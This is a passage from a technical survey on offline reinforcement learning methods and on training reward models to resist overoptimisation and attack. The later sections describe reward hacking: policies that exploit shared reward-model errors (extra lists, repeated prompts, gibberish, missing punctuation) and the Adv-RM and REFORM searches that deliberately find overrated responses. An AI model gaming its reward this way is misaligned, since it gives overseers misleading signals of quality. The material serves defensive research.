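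Defending against a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the victims. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster attack methods that would supply many more kinds of attack to train on. The defence also weakened ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final victim was still superhuman but lost 66% of games to the original KataGo network.

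KataGo itself has since begun moving to transformers. Version 1.17.0, released in July 2026, was the first official release to support them, and the main training run began switching to them for self-play in late August. KataGo's project page now lists a transformer as its strongest reliably rated network but reports no test of the new networks against cyclic attacks. The 2024 experiment gives no reason to expect that changing the architecture alone will protect them.

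## Acting cautiously where data are missing

KataGo's developer could fill a gap in the training data by adding ring positions and having the program play them out. A team that has only old records, such as a robot's logs or a hospital's treatment histories, cannot do this, because trying a new action may be dangerous or impossible. If the team uses offline reinforcement learning, its critic still outputs a value for every action, including those nobody has tried, so the team needs a rule for how far to trust each value.

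### How one wrong estimate spreads

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) uses the term *extrapolation error* for unrealistic value estimates on unseen state-action pairs, such as the hallway robot's estimate of 20 for idling. The maximum in the Bellman target selects such an estimate, and if the estimate is too high by $\delta$, the target is too high by $\gamma\delta$.

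Repeated updates can then amplify the error. Suppose all actions are equally good, but every state has one untried action that the network rates $\delta$ above the familiar ones. In the first round the maximum is too high by $\delta$. This raises the familiar estimates by $\gamma\delta$, the untried action stays $\delta$ above them, and the maximum is now too high by $\delta + \gamma\delta$. In the limit, the excess is

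$$\delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ this is $100\delta$, so a repeated error of 0.1 grows to 10. It reaches 6.3 after 100 rounds.

The excess can also grow without limit. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, prove that training can diverge when each rise in the familiar values also raises the unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar value rises by 1.02 for each rise of 1 in the familiar value, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ each round multiplies the existing excess by about 1.01 before adding $\delta$.

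### The experiments that exposed the problem

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup demonstrated the failure on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an actor-critic method that trains the policy to output the action its critic rates highest. One DDPG agent collected data by acting, and a second learned from those data without ever acting. The researchers tried three datasets of a million steps each:

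- all the experience from a complete training run with a lot of random exploration
- the experience of an agent still in training, with both agents learning from the same data at the same time
- demonstrations by a trained expert.

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second case is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The acting agent's estimates stayed stable, while the offline agent did worse in every trial. The problem occurred even with the first dataset, which was large and varied. With the expert's data, the offline agent soon began to prefer actions the expert had not taken.

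Online agents have a milder version of the problem because they can collect new experience. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) gave an online agent's critic many extra learned features of the state and action. The critic's value estimates sometimes jumped, and the agent's performance dipped at the same times. They fixed this by clipping the next-state value in each target to the range of values that the critic gave to recorded actions. Clipping limits the error until new experience corrects the estimate. An offline agent gets no new experience, so it needs a stronger remedy.

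### Keeping to familiar actions

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed *batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ), which considers only actions similar to those in the data. A generative network learns which actions the dataset contains in each kind of state and generates $n$ candidates. A second network can adjust each candidate by at most $\Phi$, and BCQ selects the one with the highest value under the critic. BCQ imitates the data when $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as $n$ and $\Phi$ grow.

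If the hallway robot's data contain only docking, a good generator produces only docking, so the target for entering the charging room is 8, the correct value. BCQ also trains two critics and gives more weight to the lower of their estimates. With a weight of 0.75 on the lower estimate, 6 and 10 combine to 7.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup prove that in environments with finitely many states and no randomness, an exact version of BCQ finds the best policy that stays within the data, provided the data consist of complete episodes. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. In their experiments, BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task. It clearly outperformed an expert demonstrator whose actions were replaced by random ones 30% of the time and made noisy otherwise. On clean expert data, simple imitation did best.

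BCQ suits datasets that already contain good actions. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, note that such methods often fail to find the best policy when the data come from mediocre policies. The generator is also harder to train when several policies collected the data.

### Pushing down unsupported values

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the set of actions open and change the critic's loss instead. With $y$ as the usual Bellman target, *conservative Q-learning* (CQL) minimises

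$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim \text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Bigr]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\bigr]$$

The logarithm is close to the highest value in the state when one action is well ahead. The penalty is therefore large when an action outside the data has a much higher value than the recorded ones. In the charging room, suppose that docking is the only recorded action and that its value stays at 10. The penalty and its downward push on idling are then:

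| Estimate for idling | Penalty, before multiplying by $\alpha$ | Push on idling, as a share of $\alpha$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The downward push on idling's value almost vanishes once that value is well below docking's. The penalty also pushes docking's value up by the same amount, and only the Bellman term counteracts this. The value of a recorded action can therefore end up slightly overestimated, so CQL's guarantee covers the policy's average value in a state rather than the value of each action.

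In the idealised version that Kumar and colleagues analyse, each step lowers the policy's estimated value by $\alpha$ times

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

This is zero for a policy that imitates the data, 1 for one that always takes an action found half the time in the data, and 9 for one that always takes an action found a tenth of the time. The deductions add up over future steps as rewards do. If $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error, the estimate is, with high probability, no higher than the policy's true value. The proofs cover tables of values, linear functions and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

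Kumar and colleagues checked the bound by subtracting the policy's true value from the critic's prediction on three Hopper datasets. Positive numbers are overestimates.

| Data collected by | CQL | CQL without the upward push | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A mediocre policy and an expert | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| A policy during training | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,470 |
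| A mediocre policy | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

In the comparison in "Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning", conservative Q-learning (CQL) was the only method that never overestimated values. Raising the values of actions in the dataset made its estimates much less pessimistic. CQL is most useful when the data come from a mix of good and bad policies. On a mixture of random and expert Hopper data, it scored 110.5 and the next best method scored 11.1, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

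### Learning only from recorded actions

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) never uses the value of an unrecorded action in training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, replace the maximum with a state value $V(s)$ that they fit to the values of recorded actions, using an asymmetric squared loss:

$$L_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\tau u^2 & u\ge 0\\ (1-\tau)u^2 & u<0\end{cases}\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

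At $\tau=0.5$ the result is the mean. As $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches the highest value among the recorded actions.

Suppose the data contain docking, worth 10, and idling, worth 2, equally often. The loss is lowest at $V = 2+8\tau$, which is 6 at $\tau=0.5$, 7.6 at 0.7 and 9.2 at 0.9. With $V = 9.2$, the target for entering the room is $-1+0.9\times 9.2=7.28$, a little below the correct 8. If only one in ten recorded actions is docking, $V$ at $\tau=0.9$ falls to 6, so a higher $\tau$ is needed when good actions are rare. If the data contain no idling, $V$ is 10, whatever the network outputs for idling.

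The separate $V$ also keeps the critic from overvaluing risky actions. If an action sometimes leads to a very good state by luck, an asymmetric loss on the full target would overweight those lucky outcomes. IQL applies the asymmetry only across actions and uses an ordinary squared loss to average over outcomes.

The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted by $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$. At $\beta=1$, docking gets about 3,000 times the weight of idling.

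According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, setting $\tau = 0.7$ in IQL balances use of the best recorded actions against noise in a finite sample. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high $\tau$ cut IQL's total return by 16.2%.

Gulcehre and colleagues take a more cautious approach, training a critic to estimate only the value of the policy that collected the data. The agent acts greedily on these estimates after training. An added ranking loss pushes the estimated values of actions from successful episodes above those of all other actions. Improving the policy only once limits how far errors can spread, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that single-step methods do very poorly when the agent must combine good parts of different episodes. IQL suits these tasks better because it propagates values through many steps.

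### Taking the lowest of many estimates

An ensemble of critics can penalise uncertain actions specifically. Critics that start from different random weights learn similar values where data are plentiful and tend to differ elsewhere. An and colleagues' SAC-N trains $N$ critics and uses the lowest estimate both to compute the critics' targets and to train the policy. If the estimates for an action are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest averages about $m-1.54\sigma$ for 10 critics and $m-3.04\sigma$ for 500, so each further increase in caution takes many more critics.

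SAC-N averaged a score of 84.5 on 18 datasets for simulated walking and running, compared with 73.7 for CQL. However, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics on some Hopper datasets, which may explain why Kumar and colleagues still saw huge overestimates with 20 critics.

An and colleagues traced the need for so many critics to similar slopes in the critics' value estimates. Suppose two critics both value a recorded action at 5. If changing the action raises both estimates by 2, the minimum is 7 and gives no protection. If the change raises one estimate by 2 and lowers the other by 2, the minimum is 3. Their second method, EDAC, adds a loss that penalises similarity between the critics' gradients with respect to the action. It averaged 85.2 with fewer than 50 critics. In the Hopper setting that needed the most critics, 1,000 training steps took 31 seconds with EDAC, 44 with SAC-N and 38 with CQL.

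Researchers are still looking for measures of uncertainty that need less computation. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again describes ensemble size as a weakness of SAC-N. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) use only two critics and take the lower of their two estimates, which equals the mean minus half the difference. They then shift the policy's action slightly in the direction that raises this lower estimate, and use the shifted action in the updates. This improved two existing offline methods. But two critics can easily give similar estimates for a bad action by chance.

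### Controlling the network outside the data

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) tries to change how the network extrapolates, which the remedies so far leave as it is. ReLU networks tend to continue in a straight line outside their data. If the estimated value is rising at the edge of the data, it keeps rising, and the action with the highest estimate is at the limit of what the robot can do. In one Hopper dataset, the average recorded action had 62% of the maximum possible size, while the actions with the highest estimated values averaged 95%.

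*Layer normalisation* rescales the numbers inside each layer to a standard mean and spread, which stops the output from growing without bound. But a bounded estimate can be too high. With layer normalisation, the highest-valued actions in the same test still averaged 94% of the maximum size.

The paper's method, PARS, therefore multiplies all rewards by a large constant. This forces a normalised network to distinguish inputs more finely, so raising the value of a recorded action has less effect on distant ones. PARS also trains the critic to give the lowest possible value to actions the robot cannot perform, such as a motor command of 150 when the limit is 1. The values then tend to slope downwards outside the data. Placing the impossible actions too close to the real limit worsened performance, probably because the penalty distorted the values of usable actions.

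The paper compares the methods on three groups of tasks: mazes that a four-legged robot must cross, tasks for a robotic hand, and walking and running.

| Method | Mazes | Robotic hand | Walking and running |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CQL | 40.8 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
| IQL | 50.7 | 69.3 | 59.9 |
| SAC-N | 0.0 | 22.0 | 76.3 |
| EDAC | 0.0 | 35.4 | 76.0 |
| PARS | 81.6 | 79.9 | 77.3 |

The large ensembles did well at walking and running but failed completely in the mazes, where the agent must combine parts of different episodes and gets a reward only at the goal. IQL is the safer of the older choices there. PARS was best in all three groups, but that result came from trying about ten sets of hyperparameters, and a team without a simulator could not check which set works best. Adding the reward scaling and layer normalisation to IQL raised its score on one of the largest mazes from 13.3 to 36.6. Adding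 the penalty as well made almost no difference, which makes sense because IQL never uses the values of unrecorded actions.

### When caution goes too far

An overcautious agent stays close to the recorded actions even where the data contain clearly better alternatives, and its critic predicts returns below those that the recorded policy actually earned. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a related problem, in which CQL's performance fell when more random behaviour was mixed into expert data. CQL raises the values of actions that are common in the data, and as the share of random data grows, more of those actions are bad.

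Each method has settings that control caution: $n$ and $\Phi$ in BCQ, $\alpha$ in CQL, $\tau$ and $\beta$ in IQL, and the number or diversity of critics in an ensemble. A developer who cannot run live trials can start with settings that keep the policy close to imitation, then relax them in stages, checking the results against the data at each stage.

First, the critic's predictions should be plausible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, no return can exceed 100, so any higher prediction is wrong. A prediction far above the best recorded return is suspicious, though it might be right if the policy combines good parts of several episodes. If the predictions for recorded starting states are on average lower than the recorded returns from those states, the method is probably too cautious, because copying the recorded behavior would earn more than the critic predicts.

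Second, the developer can check whether an ensemble's critics disagree more about the new policy's actions than about the recorded ones. An and colleagues found that critics disagreed much more about random actions than about recorded ones. If disagreement rises sharply when the developer relaxes the setting, the policy has probably left the region that the data cover.

The third check is the distance between the new policy's actions and the recorded ones. A large distance is not necessarily a fault, since An and colleagues' methods chose a wider range of actions than CQL and scored higher. But if the predicted return rises only as the actions move away from the data, the predicted improvement may be extrapolation error.

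For CQL, an automatic rule can replace part of this search. The developer still chooses a target for the gap between the logarithm term and the average value of the recorded actions. Training then raises $\alpha$ when the gap is above the target and lowers it when the gap is below. None of these checks measures the new policy's actual return.

### When the critic is not the main limit

Even with a cautious critic, a poor method of extracting a policy can waste much of what the critic has learned. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared ways of training the critic with ways of extracting a policy from it, varying the amount of data for each step separately across eight environments.

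One extraction method, IQL's weighted imitation, can only reweight recorded actions. Another, DDPG+BC, follows the critic's gradient towards higher-valued actions while an imitation term keeps the policy near the data. DDPG+BC matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. On a simulated running task, with critics trained in the same way, switching to DDPG+BC raised the score from 71 to 101 for IQL critics and from 78 to 131 for critics that estimate the value of the data-collecting policy.

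Park and colleagues also found that the policies were often close to optimal in states like those in the data but did badly in new states they reached during use. Caution about actions does not solve this. Kumar and colleagues point out that offline training evaluates the critic on unfamiliar actions but only in recorded states, so unfamiliar states first appear when the policy runs. Park and colleagues suggest collecting data that cover more states, even if the recorded behaviour is worse, or using the critic to keep improving the policy while it runs.

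These results do not contradict the Hopper experiments. Park and colleagues deliberately studied critics whose training does not depend on the learned policy, and the two in the running task never use unrecorded actions in their targets, which removes the main cause of divergence. The PARS results suggest that value learning matters again once the policy may leave the data. PARS keeps the policy extraction of TD3+BC, an earlier method that resembles DDPG+BC, and mainly changes the critic. The average maze score rose from 20.5 to 81.6. A developer should therefore check that the current critic's estimates are stable and, if they are, try a different extraction method before designing a new critic.

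### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model that scores whole responses has no Bellman target, so its errors do not feed back into its own training. But the policy still seeks out the responses it overrates, and developers can use an ensemble to be cautious about them. The usual ways to combine $k$ scores are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty on disagreement:

$$\bar r(x,y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\bigl[r_i(x,y)\bigr]$$

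Suppose four reward models score three responses, and $\lambda=0.5$:

| Response | True quality | Four scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound answer | 6 | 5, 6, 5, 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Answer that fools three models | 1 | 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer that fools all four | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Of the first two answers, the mean gives the bad one a higher score, while the minimum and the penalised mean give the good one a higher score. All three rules score the third answer highest, because the models make the same mistake about it and there is no disagreement between them to reveal it.

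In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Like Gao and colleagues, they labelled the training data with a large gold reward model. With best-of-$n$, using the minimum or the penalised mean of the members' scores almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved the gold score by up to 70%, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, both rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

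Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in the same year. Their ensembles also beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in finetuning. But policies trained against the ensembles still exploited errors that every member shared. For instance, policies trained to be helpful produced more lists, and those trained to write factually consistent summaries left out numbers.

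The two studies measured quality differently, which may explain part of the contrast. Coste and colleagues' reward models learned from the gold model's labels, so a superficial preference in those labels counted as true quality. When the labels come from people, every model in the ensemble can learn the same misleading pattern, and the policy can exploit it.

### Does disagreement reveal a bad score?

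Correlation between the members' errors determines how much an ensemble can help. Let each member's error have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two members. Then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error}=\sigma^2\Bigl(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\Bigr),\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

where disagreement is the sample variance of the members' scores. For five members with $\sigma=2$ and $\rho=0.8$, the mean's error has a variance of 3.36, compared with 4 for a single model. If 100 responses are equally good and the errors are normal, the highest score is too high by an average of 5.0 with one model, 4.6 with this ensemble and 2.2 with five independent models.

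Disagreement among the members would not identify the overrated winner in this example. If the errors are normally distributed with the same variance on every response, the spread of the members' scores is independent of their mean, so the members disagree no more about the winner than about any other response. Disagreement is a useful warning only if it is larger where the scores are less accurate. This is often true for unfamiliar inputs, but not when all the members extrapolate in the same direction, as critics with similar slopes do.

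*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* made policy training more cautious where its ten reward models disagreed more, which lowered the risk of producing a policy worse than the original. The reward models were all scoring layers on the same frozen language model. Such an ensemble takes little compute, and its disagreement can reveal uncertainty in the scoring layers. But if the frozen model represents two different answers in almost the same way, all ten layers will tend to give them similar scores.

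A developer can use responses from a closed-loop test to check whether ensemble disagreement warns of overrated responses. The developer uses the gold score to find responses the ensemble overrated, pairs each with an accurately scored one, and counts how often the ensemble disagrees more about the overrated response. A result near 50% means that disagreement is useless as a warning. The responses should come from a policy trained against the ensemble's combined score, because that training favours errors on which the members agree. Disagreement may therefore fail as a warning on these responses even if it works on the original policy's responses.

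## Training reward models to withstand shift and attack

An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share. To remove such an error, a developer has to train the reward model differently, by changing the data, changing the loss, or searching for failures and training on them. Wu and colleagues changed the loss in their paraphrase training, and Master-RM changed the data by using truncated answers. HARVE, by Liu and colleagues, instead edits the last layer of a trained model.

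### Pairs that separate quality from style

In *RRM* (2024), Liu, Xiong and colleagues trace many errors to how developers build preference data. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a reward model struggles to tell a preference for better answers from a preference for length, formatting or emojis. To fix this, they add pairs that mix responses to different prompts.

Suppose annotators chose the longer answer to each of these questions:

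| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | A bulleted list of times for soft, medium and firm yolks | "About nine minutes." |
| How do I repot a fern? | A bulleted list of six steps | "Use a bigger pot." |

The developer can attach both fern answers to the egg question and label the pair a tie. Neither answers the question and they differ mainly in length and bullets, so the label trains the model not to score an answer higher for these features alone. The developer can also pair "About nine minutes" with the six fern steps and label the short answer as better.

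The usual loss for a tie is $-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is lowest when the scores are equal. In the earlier reward model, $a \times \text{quality} + b \times \text{length}$, ordinary pairs determined only $a+b$. If the fern answers have quality 0 for the egg question and lengths 1 and 6, then $\Delta = 5b$, and the loss is lowest at $b=0$. A more flexible model could fit every tie and still score long on-topic answers higher, by adding the length term only when an answer is on topic.

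The published version of *RRM* reports that a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. A policy trained with this model using DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 52.49% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.46% for a policy trained with the standard model.

This gain may not come from the off-topic comparisons. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested responses from other prompts as an attack on an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the attack succeeded on none of 128 prompts. If ordinary models already rank off-topic answers last, the ties probably contribute more to the gain.

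*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also uses ties between irrelevant answers, and its method, CROME, adds pairs of on-topic answers that differ in one attribute of quality. For the egg question, a degraded copy of the good list might give two minutes for a firm yolk and change nothing else. The lengths are equal, so $\Delta = a \times (\text{difference in quality})$, and the model can lower its loss only by detecting the error. CROME also makes upgraded copies of weak answers. The approach depends on a list of the attributes that matter, and if an edit changes something else as well, the label trains the model to respond to that change too.

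### Controlling the size of scores

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, so adding a constant to every score does not change it. It also sets no limit on how large the differences become. Suppose a reward model ranks every training pair correctly by a margin of 2, which gives a loss of 0.127. Doubling all its scores cuts the loss to 0.018, and doubling them again cuts it to 0.0003. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart even though the ranking stays the same.

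Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, examined where this growth happens. The score is the dot product of the last layer's weights $w$ and the hidden state $h$, so

$$r = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\psi$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is a vector's length, or norm, and $\psi$ is the angle between the two. In their models $\|w\|$ stayed close to its starting value of 1. The distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew instead, and in some pairs it became very large. On unfamiliar text, the norms then fell in a different range from those on the training data.

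Their remedy, *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation*, adds a penalty on the average score in each training batch $B$:

$$\lambda\Bigl(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\bigl[r(x_i,y_{c,i})+r(x_i,y_{r,i})\bigr]\Bigr)^2$$

If one pair scores 7 and 5 and another scores 1 and −1, the average score is 3 and the penalty is $9\lambda$. Lowering the first pair to 1 and −1 removes the penalty without changing the Bradley-Terry loss. But two pairs that each score 10 and −10 also have an average of zero, so the penalty doesn't directly limit the gap within a pair.

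The penalty discourages outlying pairs. Let $m$ be the midpoint of a pair's two scores. Over random batches, the squared term averages to the squared mean of $m$ plus the variance of $m$ divided by $|B|$, so the penalty is lower when pairs have similar midpoints. Hong and colleagues instead explain the method with a gradient proportional to each response's own score. That gradient comes from penalizing the squares of individual scores, which would also limit the gap between a pair's two scores. Anyone adopting the method should check which penalty the code applies.

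Hong and colleagues trained reward models on responses from 17 language models and used a larger reward model as the gold measure. They tested new prompts, responses from four new language models, and both changes together. A standard reward model's rank agreement with the gold model was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the responses also came from new models. This matches the translation experiment, where changing the responses did more harm than changing the prompts. The penalty gave the best agreement in every test. Dividing the scores by their size gave worse agreement than standard training in every test, so the size of a score seems to carry some useful information.

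RM-Bench sorts pairs by style, meaning length and formatting. In hard pairs the worse response has the more attractive style, in easy pairs the better response has it, and in normal pairs the styles match. The penalty shifted accuracy from easy pairs to hard ones:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
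| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Hong and colleagues argue that this trade-off is worthwhile because earlier work found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well policies turn out. A policy trained with $\lambda = 0.001$ wrote answers with an average length of 1,337, compared with 2,180 for one trained with the standard model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.02% instead of 8.41%. The paper calls this a 7% increase, but the difference is 0.6 percentage points and could easily be noise, so the shorter answers are the clearer benefit.

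### Keeping what the language model knew

A reward model's scoring layer starts with random weights, and early in training its gradients can distort hidden states that were useful for understanding text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, counter this by keeping the original output layer and training it to go on generating text from the same hidden states. The loss of their *generalizable reward model* (GRM) is

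$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

In the simplest version, $L_{\text{text}}$ trains the network to give the chosen responses a high probability. Yang and colleagues derive the idea from training against an adversarial policy, but the final method uses no adversary and needs no extra data.

They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on two amounts of data and measured accuracy on pairs from the same source and from two others:

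| Training pairs | Test pairs | Standard | Ensemble of 3 | GRM |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 400,000 | Same source | 72.1% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4% | 76.8% | 79.8% |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Same source | 68.8% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 78.7% |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 73.0% |

GRM helped most on one of the unfamiliar sources and when data were scarce. However, preserving the hidden states completely doesn't work. A model with frozen language-model layers reached only 63.8% on the same source with 400,000 pairs.

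In closed-loop tests with 7-billion-parameter reward models, best-of-405 sampling raised the gold score by about 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with the standard model. Under PPO, the gold score kept rising with GRM but fell with the standard model. The prompts in these tests came from the same dataset as the reward models' training pairs, so the tests covered drift in the policy's responses but not a change in the prompts.

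### Learning ratings and preferences together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did change the source of the prompts in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, and GRM was less reliable. With 2-billion-parameter models, its gold score rose under PPO but fell under best-of-$n$ as $n$ increased. The gold score for ODIN, an earlier method that learns separate scores for quality and length, rose modestly under best-of-$n$ but fell under PPO.

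Their own method, SMORM, trains two scoring layers on one network. One learns from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other learns to predict ratings $g$ of attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity:

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(w_S\cdot(h_c-h_r)\bigr)+\|W_M h-g\|^2$$

Two answers that the preference layer scores similarly may have different correctness ratings, so the network has to represent the difference. The ratings and preferences can come from different responses.

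SMORM's gold score rose under both best-of-$n$ and PPO on the new prompts. Using the preference layer alone worked about as well as averaging both layers, which suggests that the ratings helped by improving the shared hidden states. Training two separate models and averaging their scores worked less well, and under best-of-$n$ it was worse than a standard reward model. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, neither the standard model nor GRM clearly overoptimised on the new prompts, though SMORM still reached higher gold scores. Overoptimisation may therefore be a smaller problem for developers using larger models.

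Zhang and colleagues also prove that the average predicted rating is at least $c\,r_S-\varepsilon$, where $r_S$ is the preference score. This bound offers little protection by itself. The proof assumes bounded hidden states, and any two linear scores on bounded inputs satisfy the inequality once $\varepsilon$ is large enough. The bound also applies to predicted ratings, which can be wrong.

### Adv-RM: training on failures that a generator finds

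The changes to the data and the loss don't depend on which errors a particular reward model makes. Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, looks for those errors. It uses a target reward model $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$, and assumes that a response is probably bad if the target likes it and the second model strongly dislikes it. The loop has four steps:

1. Train a language model by reinforcement learning to write responses that maximise $R_1-\lambda R_2$, with a much lower reward if $R_1$ is below the average for ordinary responses to the prompt.
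2. Keep the responses that pass this threshold and have a disagreement at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.
3. Pair each one, as the rejected response, with an ordinary response that scores above average.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrain the reward model from scratch and attack it again.

The weight $\lambda$ on the second model's score was around 10, so the generator's reward rises most when it lowers that score. With $\lambda=10$, a response scored 1 by the target and 0 by the second model gets a reward of 1, while a response scored 0.5 and −3 gets 30.5. The attack's success rate fell from 92.9% to 16.4% when Bukharin and colleagues gave the two models equal weight, and to zero when they removed the threshold.

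Nobody checks the new labels, so their accuracy depends on the assumption that responses with high disagreement are low quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption against a gold model. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on the generator's responses. Large disagreement can therefore guide a search well, even where subtracting disagreement from every score during policy training would mostly add noise.

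Before retraining, the attack was very effective. Bukharin and colleagues counted a strict success when the target scored a response above average and the gold score was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. By this standard, the attack succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts and all 128 test prompts. An ordinary policy trained for three times the best number of steps succeeded on 2.9% and 1.3%. The attack also worked on public reward models, according to human judges who compared its responses with ordinary ones:

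| Target | Success rate | Typical weakness |
|---|---:|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | Responses that repeat the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | Missing punctuation |

A 405-billion-parameter language-model judge confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, so the results here also depend on the choice of gold measure.

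After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer succeeded. The experiment retrained models with 8 billion parameters and did not repair the three public ones. Each round trained a new generator against the new reward model, which is a harder test than replaying old attacks. But the generator always used the same method, and it cannot find responses that both reward models overrate. It also searches readable text, so its failure is little evidence that the models would withstand gibberish like TOMPA's. A new variation of the attack might still succeed, as happened repeatedly in Go after KataGo learned to stop an earlier one.

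Policy training is a more independent test, since an ordinary policy isn't trained to make reward models disagree. With the repaired reward model, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a standard one. But in the synthetic tests, its best gold score improved only slightly, so the method mainly helps a developer who can't tell when to stop training. The repair raised RewardBench accuracy only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a fixed benchmark would not have shown most of the benefit.

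Adv-RM takes about three times as much compute as ordinary training. One reward model and one policy took 224 GPU-hours, and two rounds of Adv-RM raised the total to 672, mostly for training the generators. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar to one another.

### REFORM: letting the reward model guide the search

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) introduce REFORM, a method that searches for good answers that the reward model scores too low and bad answers that it scores too high. It does this without training a generator by reinforcement learning.

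To find an underrated good answer, REFORM starts with a policy that writes good answers. At each position the policy proposes its $k$ most likely next tokens, and the search picks the token $t$ that minimises

$$r(x,y_{<i},t)-\alpha\log\pi(t\mid x,y_{<i})$$

The reward term steers towards low scores, and the other term keeps the text fluent. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens if $\alpha$ is positive.) For bad answers, the proposals come from a policy trained on reversed preferences, and the search picks tokens that raise the score. The reward model was trained on complete responses, so its scores for unfinished ones are only rough estimates.

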